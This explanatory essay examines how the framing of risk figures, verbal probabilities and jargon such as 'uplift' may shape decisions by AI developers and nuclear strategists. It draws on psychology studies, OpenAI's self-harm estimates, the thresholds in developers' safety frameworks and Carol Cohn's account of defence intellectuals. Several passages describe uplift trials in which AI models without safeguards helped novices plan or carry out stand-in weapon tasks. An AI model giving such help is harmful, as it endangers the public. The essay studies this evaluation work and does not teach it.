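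Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further unit affects them less than the one before. Gaining $20 instead of $10 feels like a bigger improvement than gaining $120 instead of $110. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, gives their later estimate of this curve for money, in which felt value grows with the amount to the power of 0.88. If lives follow the same curve, saving 200 people has a value of about 106, but a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only about 93, so people prefer the certain programme. For deaths, 400 certain ones weigh about 195 and a two-thirds chance of 600 weighs about 186, so people prefer the gamble. (These sums leave out the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities.)

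The psychologist David Mandel suggested a simpler explanation, which is that "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200 will be. In that case, the two versions describe different programmes, and people who switch their choice are not being inconsistent. *Exactly* (2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, reports a replication designed to test this objection, in which the effect persisted with more precise wording.

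The effect is real, but about half as large as it first appeared. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. Kühberger reports that in a pooled analysis of more than 40 similar studies, 63% of people chose the certain option when the text mentioned lives saved or other gains, and 41% did when it mentioned losses. A later set of experiments varied the numbers, how the probabilities were stated and what was at stake, from human lives to crops, and found an average gap of about 26 percentage points.

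Most replications during the COVID-19 pandemic found an effect at least as large as Klein and colleagues did. One exception was *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025), which asked 1,000 Americans how they would relax their own state's restrictions, with 600 deaths a week at stake. The gap between the two wordings was about five points, which could have been chance. Perhaps people resist framing when a choice feels real, though most of the other replications suggest otherwise. In Gaines's own survey, the gap was about 20 points among people who knew someone who had died of COVID, but that group was too small for a firm conclusion.

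Other kinds of framing have weaker effects on behaviour. Kühberger cites an analysis of 25 food studies in which describing a product by its benefits strongly improved people's attitudes to it (0.82 standard deviations) but hardly changed what they intended to do (0.05). A more reassuring summary of a model's risks might likewise make a manager feel better about a release without changing the decision.

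### Doctors and forensic psychologists

Expertise gives little protection against framing. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Gaines adds that Tversky also gave the problem to public-health officials, whose answers were inconsistent too. Kahneman recalled that they reacted with "embarrassed silence" when they learned of the inconsistency.

In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) used a more realistic problem, asking 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. *Flipping Patients and Frames* explains that surgery offered better prospects over five years but a slightly larger immediate risk. Some participants read that 90 out of 100 patients survive the operation, and others read that 10 out of 100 die.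 Across all three groups, 18% of those given survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those given mortality figures. Among the physicians, the share rose from 16% to 50%.

The study shows that people who work with such figures can still react to their form, but the physicians were imagining themselves as patients and may have advised somebody else differently. McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more attractive when the two treatments were named than when they were left unidentified. The names added no new figures, but they let participants draw on what they already believed about surgery.

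Giving people both versions may remove the framing effect in some cases but not others. According to Kühberger, the effect disappeared when the political scientist James Druckman described the certain option in the disease problem as saving 200 people and letting 400 die. But in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival and mortality figures together still chose surgery more often than people who saw only mortality figures.

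A percentage and a count can also lead experts to different decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient hospitalized with a mental disorder. Some read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, and 21% of them refused to discharge him. Others read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit such an act, and 41% refused. In follow-up studies, the percentage made people picture one man who would probably hurt nobody, while the count made them picture the violent patients among the hundred.

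A later survey of 226 psychologists, *Communicating Violence Risk*, tested this explanation. If counts work by creating a mental picture, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. Both the count and the vivid description made psychologists more cautious, but only those who worked in forensic facilities, so a format that changes decisions in one workplace may have no effect in another.

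Counts don't always make a risk look bigger. When Slovic and colleagues asked clinicians to produce their own estimates, those who answered in counts gave lower figures on average than those who answered in probabilities. Clinicians also gave lower estimates when the answer sheet offered more options for small probabilities, and training did not remove this effect. An earlier study, *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, also found that estimates depended on the answer scale, and suggested that people do not have a fixed number in mind. A developer that asks its staff how likely a model is to cause a disaster may therefore get different answers depending on whether the lowest option is "less than 1%" or "less than 0.001%".

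### What "unlikely" means

A verbal probability leaves the reader to guess the number. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the report, had meant about 65%. After an official asked what the phrase meant, Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the sentence with him, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

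The meaning of "unlikely" varies almost as much. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, uses it for anything below 33%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 20% to 45%. Readers also tend to interpret the panel's phrases less extremely than it intends. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, many readers took "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%, the panel's upper limit for the phrase. A mild phrase can therefore make a danger seem more probable than its writer intended.

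The best-known case of a misread probability comes from the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion. In early 1961, the CIA was planning to land Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, to assess the plan, and they replied that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to Peter Wyden's history *Bay of Pigs* (1979), the general who led the review had meant about 30%, but that number did not reach the president. About 1,400 exiles landed in April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

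The phrase "fair chance" probably misled people, since a president could easily read it as better than 30%. But giving Kennedy the number might not have stopped the invasion. He also heard confident forecasts from the CIA and had political reasons not to abandon the exiles. And the Chiefs had been assessing a landing near the town of Trinidad, before the planners moved it to the Bay of Pigs.

Kennedy could have asked what "fair chance" meant, and readers of Anthropic's reports could ask the same about "very unlikely" misalignment or a "low" risk of catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means anything below 10%, it covers both a 9% chance and a 0.01% chance, although the first is 900 times as large. The difference hardly matters for a minor fault, but if a disaster could kill millions of people, an executive might reasonably accept a 0.01% chance of it and refuse a 9% chance.

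Developers have a fair reason to avoid numbers. No one has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so "0.3%" would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But a range such as "between 0.01% and 5%" would make that uncertainty clear. Staff can also give numbers when they want to, as Evan Hubinger did for the chance that AI kills everyone.

Words for likelihood also affect which outcome people think about. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999) compared a treatment that had "some possibility" of helping with one whose effect was "quite uncertain". People took both phrases to mean roughly the same probability, but they were much more willing to recommend the first treatment. "Some possibility" draws attention to the treatment working, and "quite uncertain" to it failing. In the same way, "there is a small chance that the model will help an attacker"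 makes readers think about the attack, while "the model is unlikely to help an attacker" makes them think about the attack not happening. Anthropic's headings use the second kind of phrase, which may affect readers even if they agree on the probability.

### Many victims and abstract descriptions

If each additional death affects people less than the one before, their concern grows more slowly than the death toll. Slovic calls this psychic numbing. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people to judge aid programmes for refugee camps. People valued saving 4,500 lives more highly in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. They seem to have responded to the proportion of the camp that was saved.

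*Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports a related experiment in which people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about one hungry girl, Rokia, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43. Adding the statistics appeared to weaken people's sympathy for Rokia.

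This second result has not held up well. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no difference between responses to the girl and to the statistics. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) found only a small average advantage for a single identified victim (r = 0.05). These studies compare a person with a statistic, so they do not rule out people becoming numb as the number of victims grows. But they give a developer little reason to expect one victim's story in a risk report to change its managers' decisions.

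According to construal-level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, involve people unlike themselves, or probably won't happen. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) uses a wedding as an example. A year beforehand, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there. An AI catastrophe lies in the future and developers consider it unlikely, so the theory predicts that they will think about it abstractly.

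Calderon and colleagues tested all four kinds of distance with 11,775 participants across 78 laboratories. Participants considered everyday actions in near or distant circumstances and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For example, making a list could be "writing things down" or "getting organized". An influential 1998 study had found that distance in time made people choose abstract descriptions more often, by 0.92 standard deviations, but the new study found an effect of 0.08. For distance in space, the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and for unlikely events it was 0.03. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this disappeared when the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions also sounding more positive.

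Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the study's language, and that some of the distances were weak or confusing. Their reanalysis of some of the data and their new replication both showed an effect of distance in time. Some of this criticism may be right, but when Calderon and colleagues excluded the 17% of participants who had failed a comprehension question, the estimates hardly changed. An effect as small as 0.08 would take almost 5,000 people to detect reliably, and the typical earlier experiment had 70. The replications in *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* also produced an average correlation below 0.10.

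Calderon and colleagues asked whether distance makes people think abstractly. They did not test whether abstract words make a harm feel distant, which is the concern about AI developers.

### 0.15% or 1.2 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The company described mental health conversations that raise safety concerns as "extremely rare". It did not convert the share into a number of people, but the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* did. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million.

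| Form | Figure | What it brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Share without signs | 99.85% of weekly users | Almost everyone uses ChatGPT without showing these signs |
| Share with signs | 0.15% of weekly users | The problem is unusual, and its rate can be compared over time |
| Small group | 3 people in a full theatre of 2,000 | The users are individuals, few enough to picture |
| Total | About 1.2 million people a week | A great many people may need a safe answer |

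News outlets reported the same estimate in different forms. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self harm* said that such conversations were rare, involving about 0.15% of users. heise online's *ChatGPT* began with "Millions of people worldwide", which overstates the estimate of 1.2 million.

The percentage is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether distress is becoming more common among users, because the total also rises when the product gains users. If ChatGPT grew to a billion weekly users and the share stayed at 0.15%, the number of people in possible danger each week would rise by 300,000 to 1.5 million. A manager who watched only the percentage could miss that increase. The total is the better guide to how much help users need and how much harm a faulty answer could do.

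Slovic and colleagues' experiment with Mr Jones suggests that a count would make decision-makers more cautious. But their count, 20 people out of 100, is easy to picture, unlike 1.2 million. If psychic numbing weakens people's response to totals that large, the three people in the theatre might trouble a manager more than the total would. No one has tested these forms of estimate on the people who decide when a chatbot is safe enough.

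Multiplying by 800 million also magnifies any error in the estimate. OpenAI warned that it has to tolerate some false alarms from its detection system to find enough of the real cases. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, that would add 400,000 people to the total. The system could also miss people who hide their intentions. OpenAI expected its estimates to change as its methods improved, and both its models and its user numbers have changed since October 2025.

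None of these forms shows how well ChatGPT answered. OpenAI estimated that an update led to 65% fewer answers that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm. This relative figure leaves out the starting rate, as uplift ratios can. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people has one such conversation a week. If the old model mishandled 10% of them, 42,000 bad answers a week would remain after the update. If it mishandled 1%, 4,200 would remain.

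OpenAI also reported that the share of answers meeting its standards on a deliberately difficult test rose from 77% to 91%. Someone could accurately describe this as a gain of 14 percentage points or as a reduction in failures of about 61%, from 23% to 9%. The company warned that the test's error rates do not represent ordinary use, so it would be wrong to apply the 9% to 1.2 million people.

OpenAI called the conversations "extremely rare" but still worked on them. It consulted more than 170 mental health experts, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. Presenting the 0.15% figure in a more striking form might have led the company to do this sooner. But Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI over their son's death two months earlier, and the lawsuit may have influenced its managers more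 than any presentation of the figure would have.

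## What does "uplift" measure, and what does it leave out?

Researchers measure uplift by giving the same task to two similar groups, letting one group use an AI model, and seeing how much better that group does. If the task resembles part of making a weapon, the difference suggests how much the model would help someone who wanted to make one. AI developers use such comparisons to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

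### One result, several numbers

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices attempted biology problems on a computer. Those with access to AI models got just over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The absolute uplift is the difference, about 12 percentage points, and the relative uplift is the ratio, about 3.4.

The study describes the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate. That number appears to be an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure instead of success rates and is higher than the relative uplift whenever the assisted group does better. A reader who multiplied 5% by 4.16 would wrongly expect an accuracy of about 21%.

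Absolute and relative uplift can also rank two dangers in opposite orders. A model that raises someone's chance of success from one in a million to five in a million gives a fivefold relative uplift but adds only four successes per million attempts. A model that raises the chance from 50% to 60% gives a 1.2-fold relative uplift but adds 100,000 successes per million attempts.

Both measures depend on what people could have done without the model, but developers define that baseline differently. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world where the best AI models date from 2023.

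Companies sometimes use a baseline that changes as other developers release models. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

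This reasoning makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody from an equally dangerous one that is already available. But small increases compound over successive releases. Suppose five companies each release a model in turn, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the one before. Each company can truthfully describe its contribution as small, yet the fifth model makes success about 2.5 times as likely as it was before the first. Comparing every model to the same fixed baseline would reveal that increase.

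### From biosecurity to AI policy

According to the online article *Uplift*, the term came to AI from biosecurity. People in that field used it to discuss how new technologies, such as cheap DNA synthesis, might let malicious people do more harm.

In a trial in early 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biology PhDs and 50 biology students to write a plan for making and releasing a biological weapon. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use a version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions. Experts graded the plans on five measures, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be statistically significant.

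The psychologist Gary Marcus reanalysed the data and was more worried. On one part of the task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. That is a fourfold relative uplift, but it is based on only five successes. If GPT-4 had made no difference, at least four of the five would still have fallen in its group by chance about 17% of the time.

Marcus also argued that even one team able to build something as deadly as COVID would be a very big deal. He was asking how bad the result would be if it were real, while OpenAI tested whether there was good evidence of a difference. The phrase "at most a mild uplift" describes the outcome of that test but sounds like a judgment about how much harm could follow. "At most" is also too strong, because such a small trial could miss a large effect.

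By May 2025, developers were converging on a "non-expert uplift" threshold for biology, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. The word had also become a verb, and in both of the following examples it refers to helping the people who are making a weapon. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". A safety framework on METR's website mentions the ability "to uplift experts" to develop a weapon of the highest severity.

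### What the thresholds say and trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's framework each set a threshold for help with known types of weapon. Only Google DeepMind's uses the word "uplift".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production (CB-1) | High | CBRN uplift level 1 |
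| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Result | Weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "Known biological or chemical threats" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
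| What the company must do | Keep up protections such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may bypass them, and security controls | Put strong safeguards against misuse in place before release, and protect the model from theft | Show in a written safety case that safeguards have made the risk of release acceptable |

"CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has committed to these protections whatever its competitors do.

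OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, the company wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, the company was revising the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI also have higher thresholds. Anthropic's covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel weapons. At that level the company must extend its protections to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. OpenAI's Critical level covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could do all the technical work themselves with the right equipment. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate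 safeguards. Google DeepMind has instead added a lower level, for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", at which it must assess the remaining risk but does not need a safety case.

The three companies differ in how clearly they describe the harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Next to its Critical level for biology, it writes that such a model "could cause millions of deaths", so a manager who looks up the rule also reads about the deaths. For novel weapons, Anthropic specifies consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, but does so in a footnote. Google DeepMind's glossary gives no number of deaths for either "significant" or "severe" harm.

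None of the three thresholds for known weapons specifies how many people the model must help. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried to make a weapon, that could mean anywhere from one success to 10,000.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A good plan on paper doesn't show that someone could carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, did practical work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

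Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for a procedure with both medical and military uses. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The relative uplift was therefore 0.79, meaning the AI group did slightly worse, but with so few successes the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.

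Other results favoured the AI group. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also got further on average, and more of its members completed the step at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

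Someone summarising this trial for an executive could accurately write "no significant uplift", "a modest benefit", "about 1.4-fold uplift" or "we cannot rule out 2.6-fold uplift". Experiments on how risk estimates are presented suggest that these summaries might lead to different decisions.

The trial was much less informative than the researchers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore consistent with the model giving either no help or a good deal of it.

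In the computer-based study, models more than tripled novices' accuracy, but in the laboratory both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed they were missing out. A developer that tests only written answers may overestimate how much its model would help a beginner with practical work.

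But the result should not reassure developers much today. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could be among the hardest steps for a real attacker. Actual uplift could therefore be higher or lower than the trial measured, depending on whether a model helps with those steps.

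### The same uplift, a hundred times the deaths

Even a precise measure of uplift does not show how many people a model might kill. An invented example makes this clear. The expected number of deaths a year is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, multiplied by the deaths each success would cause:

expected deaths = attempts × chance of success × deaths per success

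Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are then 1,000 a year. A model with a relative uplift of 2.5 raises each person's chance to 2.5 in 10,000 and expected deaths to 2,500 a year, an increase of 1,500.

Now suppose that only 10 people a year try. The model raises expected deaths by 15, from 10 to 25. The uplift is 2.5 in both cases, but the additional harm is a hundred times greater in the first.

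A small uplift can therefore do more harm than a large one. An uplift of 1.05 across 1,000 attempts would add 50 deaths a year, more than three times as many as an uplift of 2.5 across 10 attempts. Someone who hears that one model gives "mild" uplift and another gives "substantial" uplift cannot tell which is more dangerous without knowing about the attackers and their targets.

The trials can't supply that information. Their participants attempt the task because researchers have asked them to, so the results don't show how many people would try without being asked. A model might also change that number, for example by persuading someone that an attack is within reach. If the model in the first example also doubled the number of attempts, expected deaths would rise to 5,000, half of them due to the additional attempts. A trial with students also can't show how much a model would help a determined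 group with money and time.

Expected deaths are also an average. In the first example without AI, a successful attack would kill 10,000 people roughly one year in ten, and no one would die in the other years. A company's release could make a disaster much more likely even if no one died for several years afterward.

Developers do consider some of these other factors. Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm" covers the likelihood of attacks as well as their severity, and the company looks at how often people have tried to misuse similar models. OpenAI links its High level to a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. The Frontier Model Forum describes an alternative threshold based on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. This would measure risk directly, but the Forum considers it hard to apply reliably because future risks are uncertain. A company can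 test uplift in an experiment without having to guess how many people will attempt an attack next year.

### How developers have applied the thresholds

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) explains that the precautionary safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 also made the model harder to steal. According to *Uplift*, the company's own test results were concerning enough that it would not release the model without stronger safeguards, and OpenAI later did much the same. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, a model that passed the threshold could still go on sale once the required safeguards were in place. The measurement therefore determined the conditions of the release more than whether it happened.

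According to the third-party summary *CB Threat Models*, Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, probably crossed Anthropic's threshold for known weapons because it could save even experts substantial time. For models past that threshold, Anthropic's current policy commits the company to protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Opus 4.

Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, is harder to test with a trial. Researchers can recruit 150 beginners, but this threshold concerns work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A company can't easily assemble two large groups of well-funded weapons teams and compare them, so the judgement must rely more on expert opinion.

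OpenAI's decisions about cybersecurity show that a threshold can lead a developer to pause work before the evidence is complete. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is based on what a model can do without a person guiding each step, rather than on uplift, so comparing groups of people would not reveal the danger.

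### Has the word itself changed a decision?

"Uplift" is a strange name for a step towards mass murder, because in ordinary English the word suggests something pleasant, such as a benefit a company might be glad to report. It also doesn't identify the attacker who gains the ability or the people who could die.

However, a word for the victims would not replace "uplift", because a developer needs to know what its model adds to what a malicious person could already do with books, search engines and other models. Without that comparison, it might restrict a model for repeating textbook facts, or release one because all its facts were already public, even though it helped beginners use them. Critics can also check a claim about uplift. Marcus could challenge OpenAI's conclusion because the company had counted successes in two groups, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had only called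 the model "dangerous" or "safe".

The alternatives that developers use, Anthropic's "help" and OpenAI's "assistance", sound at least as kind as "uplift". Their advantage is that readers expect to learn who is helping whom to do what. When OpenAI warned that its models could "help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats", the verb was mild, but the rest of the sentence made the danger plain.

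No release, pause or safeguard is known to have depended on the word "uplift" rather than the measurement. OpenAI's phrase "mild uplift" cannot explain GPT-4's release, because the model had been on sale for most of a year when the trial's results appeared. Anthropic's current threshold for known weapons triggers safeguards much like those at Google DeepMind's threshold, although only Google DeepMind's uses the word. This is weak evidence that the word makes little difference, since the companies differ in many other ways.

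A change to Anthropic's higher threshold is closer to a case where wording could matter. In May 2026, the company stopped defining the threshold by the help a model gives to moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new definition requires a model to be able to replace a world-leading specialist, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, and the Anthropic policy log says it was made "to better track the threat model of concern". A model that greatly helped such teams but couldn't replace a top specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. However, the log doesn't identify any such model, and the revision changed what the threshold covers as well as its wording.

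The adjectives and adverbs in the thresholds leave more room for influence than "uplift" does. Anthropic requires that a model "significantly" help and OpenAI requires that its assistance be "meaningful", but neither company attaches a number to the word. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out a different threshold, for automated AI research, required judgements "more subjective than we would like". If a trial of a new model produced the same estimate as Hong and colleagues' (1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62), two reviewers could disagree about whether the help was meaningful while both applied the policy as written.

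## Did specialist language change how nuclear strategists thought?

AI developers have used words such as "uplift" for only a few years, so nobody knows how a career of using them affects a person's judgement. Nuclear strategists have discussed mass death in technical terms since the 1950s. One outsider who learned their language in the 1980s described in detail how it affected her.

### A year among the defence intellectuals

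In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn joined 47 other college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons. Their lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who moved between universities, think tanks and government and developed theories of how to deter a nuclear war or fight one. Cohn was appalled by how calmly they talked about nuclear war, but she liked many of them and found them unusually decent. She stayed for a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, where she attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students. She published her account as *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987).

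Cohn called the strategists' language "technostrategic" because their thinking followed changes in weapons technology and borrowed engineers' methods, such as mathematical modelling. It was full of euphemisms, such as "collateral damage" for dead people and "countervalue attack" for burning cities. A "clean bomb" releases more of its energy as blast and less as radiation, so "clean" refers only to the reduced radiation, although the blast also kills people. A "surgically clean" strike would supposedly destroy the enemy's weapons and injure little else, but government estimates of the deaths ranged from 2 million to 50 million.

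The analysts recognised "the Peacekeeper", President Reagan's name for the MX missile, as a euphemism and scorned it, but they themselves called the missile a "damage limitation weapon".

Other terms came from home life. The missiles on a submarine stood in a "Christmas tree farm", a "bus" delivered the warheads, and the president's annual plan for the nuclear stockpile was "the shopping list". Cohn thought such words made the weapons seem smaller and easier to control. Sexual imagery was also common, from "penetration aids" to the naval officer who invited visitors to "pat the missile". She warned against inferring the speakers' motives from it, since it came from the wider culture. People could also use crude images to criticise a plan. A former Pentagon analyst who thought limited nuclear war was ridiculous called the conflict a "pissing contest", in which both sides would use everything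 they had.

Cohn had not expected to enjoy speaking this way. Almost everyone she observed, both hawks and doves, took pleasure in using terms like "slick'ems" for submarine-launched cruise missiles. Fluency made her feel that she belonged to a small, powerful group and that the weapons were under control, and she feared nuclear war less the more she talked.

### Counting missiles instead of people

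Cohn came to think that the strategists' choice of what to count mattered more than their euphemisms. Her main example is a magazine article which concluded that, in a world where each missile carries a single warhead, "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". An attacker needs about two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo. If each side has 1,000 missiles and the attacker fires all of them, the attacker has none left, while the victim still has 500.

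The claim that the attacker ends up worse off than the victim is true only if you count missiles. A thousand nuclear explosions have devastated the victim's country, and the attacker's is untouched. Cohn could make sense of the claim only when she realised that it was about weapons. In a theory about weapons, human deaths count only as collateral damage.

She therefore doubted that blunter words would change much. She imagined a strategist who had to replace "collateral damage could be limited" with a sentence about the mass murder of 10 million people. This might make some difference, she wrote, but the strategist would still be reasoning about an imaginary war in which calm leaders know exactly what has hit them and reply in proportion.

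However, counting missiles can help prevent a war. Suppose each side has 100 missiles with ten warheads each. Twenty of the attacker's missiles could destroy all 100 of the victim's, so in a crisis both sides would have a reason to fire first. This kind of arithmetic, which Cohn found grotesque, shows why single-warhead missiles are safer. In 1993, the United States and Russia signed START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never came into force. Arms control also requires negotiators from different countries to understand one another, as Musgrave points out in *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, a lecture for a university course on nuclear weapons. Negotiators can define a term such as "strategic stability" and bargain over it.

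### How learning the language changed Cohn

At first, Cohn chose to ask her questions in plain English. The men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however well informed her questions were. When she switched to jargon, they answered at length, but she found it harder to express her own concerns. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. The nearest acceptable term was "strategic stability", which referred to a balance of weapons.

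Then she found it hard even to keep those concerns in mind. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days "without once thinking about the people who would be incinerated by them". Once, she became excited about a new strategic argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first. A day or two later, she was shocked to realise she had been discussing military reasons for not using them as though the moral ones were not enough.

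Cohn's testimony is valuable because she opposed the strategists' work, expected their language to be sanitised and had resolved to resist it. A person who already admired them might not have noticed any change. But she is one observer, and nobody spent a similar year learning the same theories in blunt words. Her outlook could also have changed because she was learning new arguments and mixing with prominent people, or because the summer workshop had provided luxurious rooms, a large fee and lunches with political figures. Her interviews with graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training might have helped to separate these causes, but she did not publish a comparison.

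Musgrave thinks the wish to belong to a powerful group changes people first and changes their language afterwards. Cohn's story partly supports this. She gave up plain English because she disliked being patronised. If Musgrave is right, a group that adopted blunter words would still draw newcomers into its way of thinking.

Colleen Larkin, who studies nuclear strategy at a University of California institute, had a similar experience. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (Larkin, 2025), she recalls reading Cohn as a student in 2016 and seeing the vocabulary as a challenge. Years later, despite Cohn's warning, she noticed she was frustrated with outsiders who recoiled from the jargon, which she attributed to her own "indoctrination". Reading Cohn may also have shaped how she interpreted her experience, so her account is not fully independent of Cohn's.

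Larkin is less critical of the language than Cohn was. She points out that every field has its own specialist language and that most people who work on nuclear weapons want to prevent a war. She also thinks they probably need some mental distance to do the job. At least some of them keep their moral feelings. The closest thing to a fistfight Larkin has seen among nuclear professionals was over the civilians who might die in a "limited" nuclear exchange.

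### Planning in plain words

By the end of her article, Cohn suspected that the language mostly served as a "gloss" that justified decisions people had made for quite different reasons. She did not conclude that it had caused the arms race. If so, the language could have changed how analysts thought without changing which weapons the government built.

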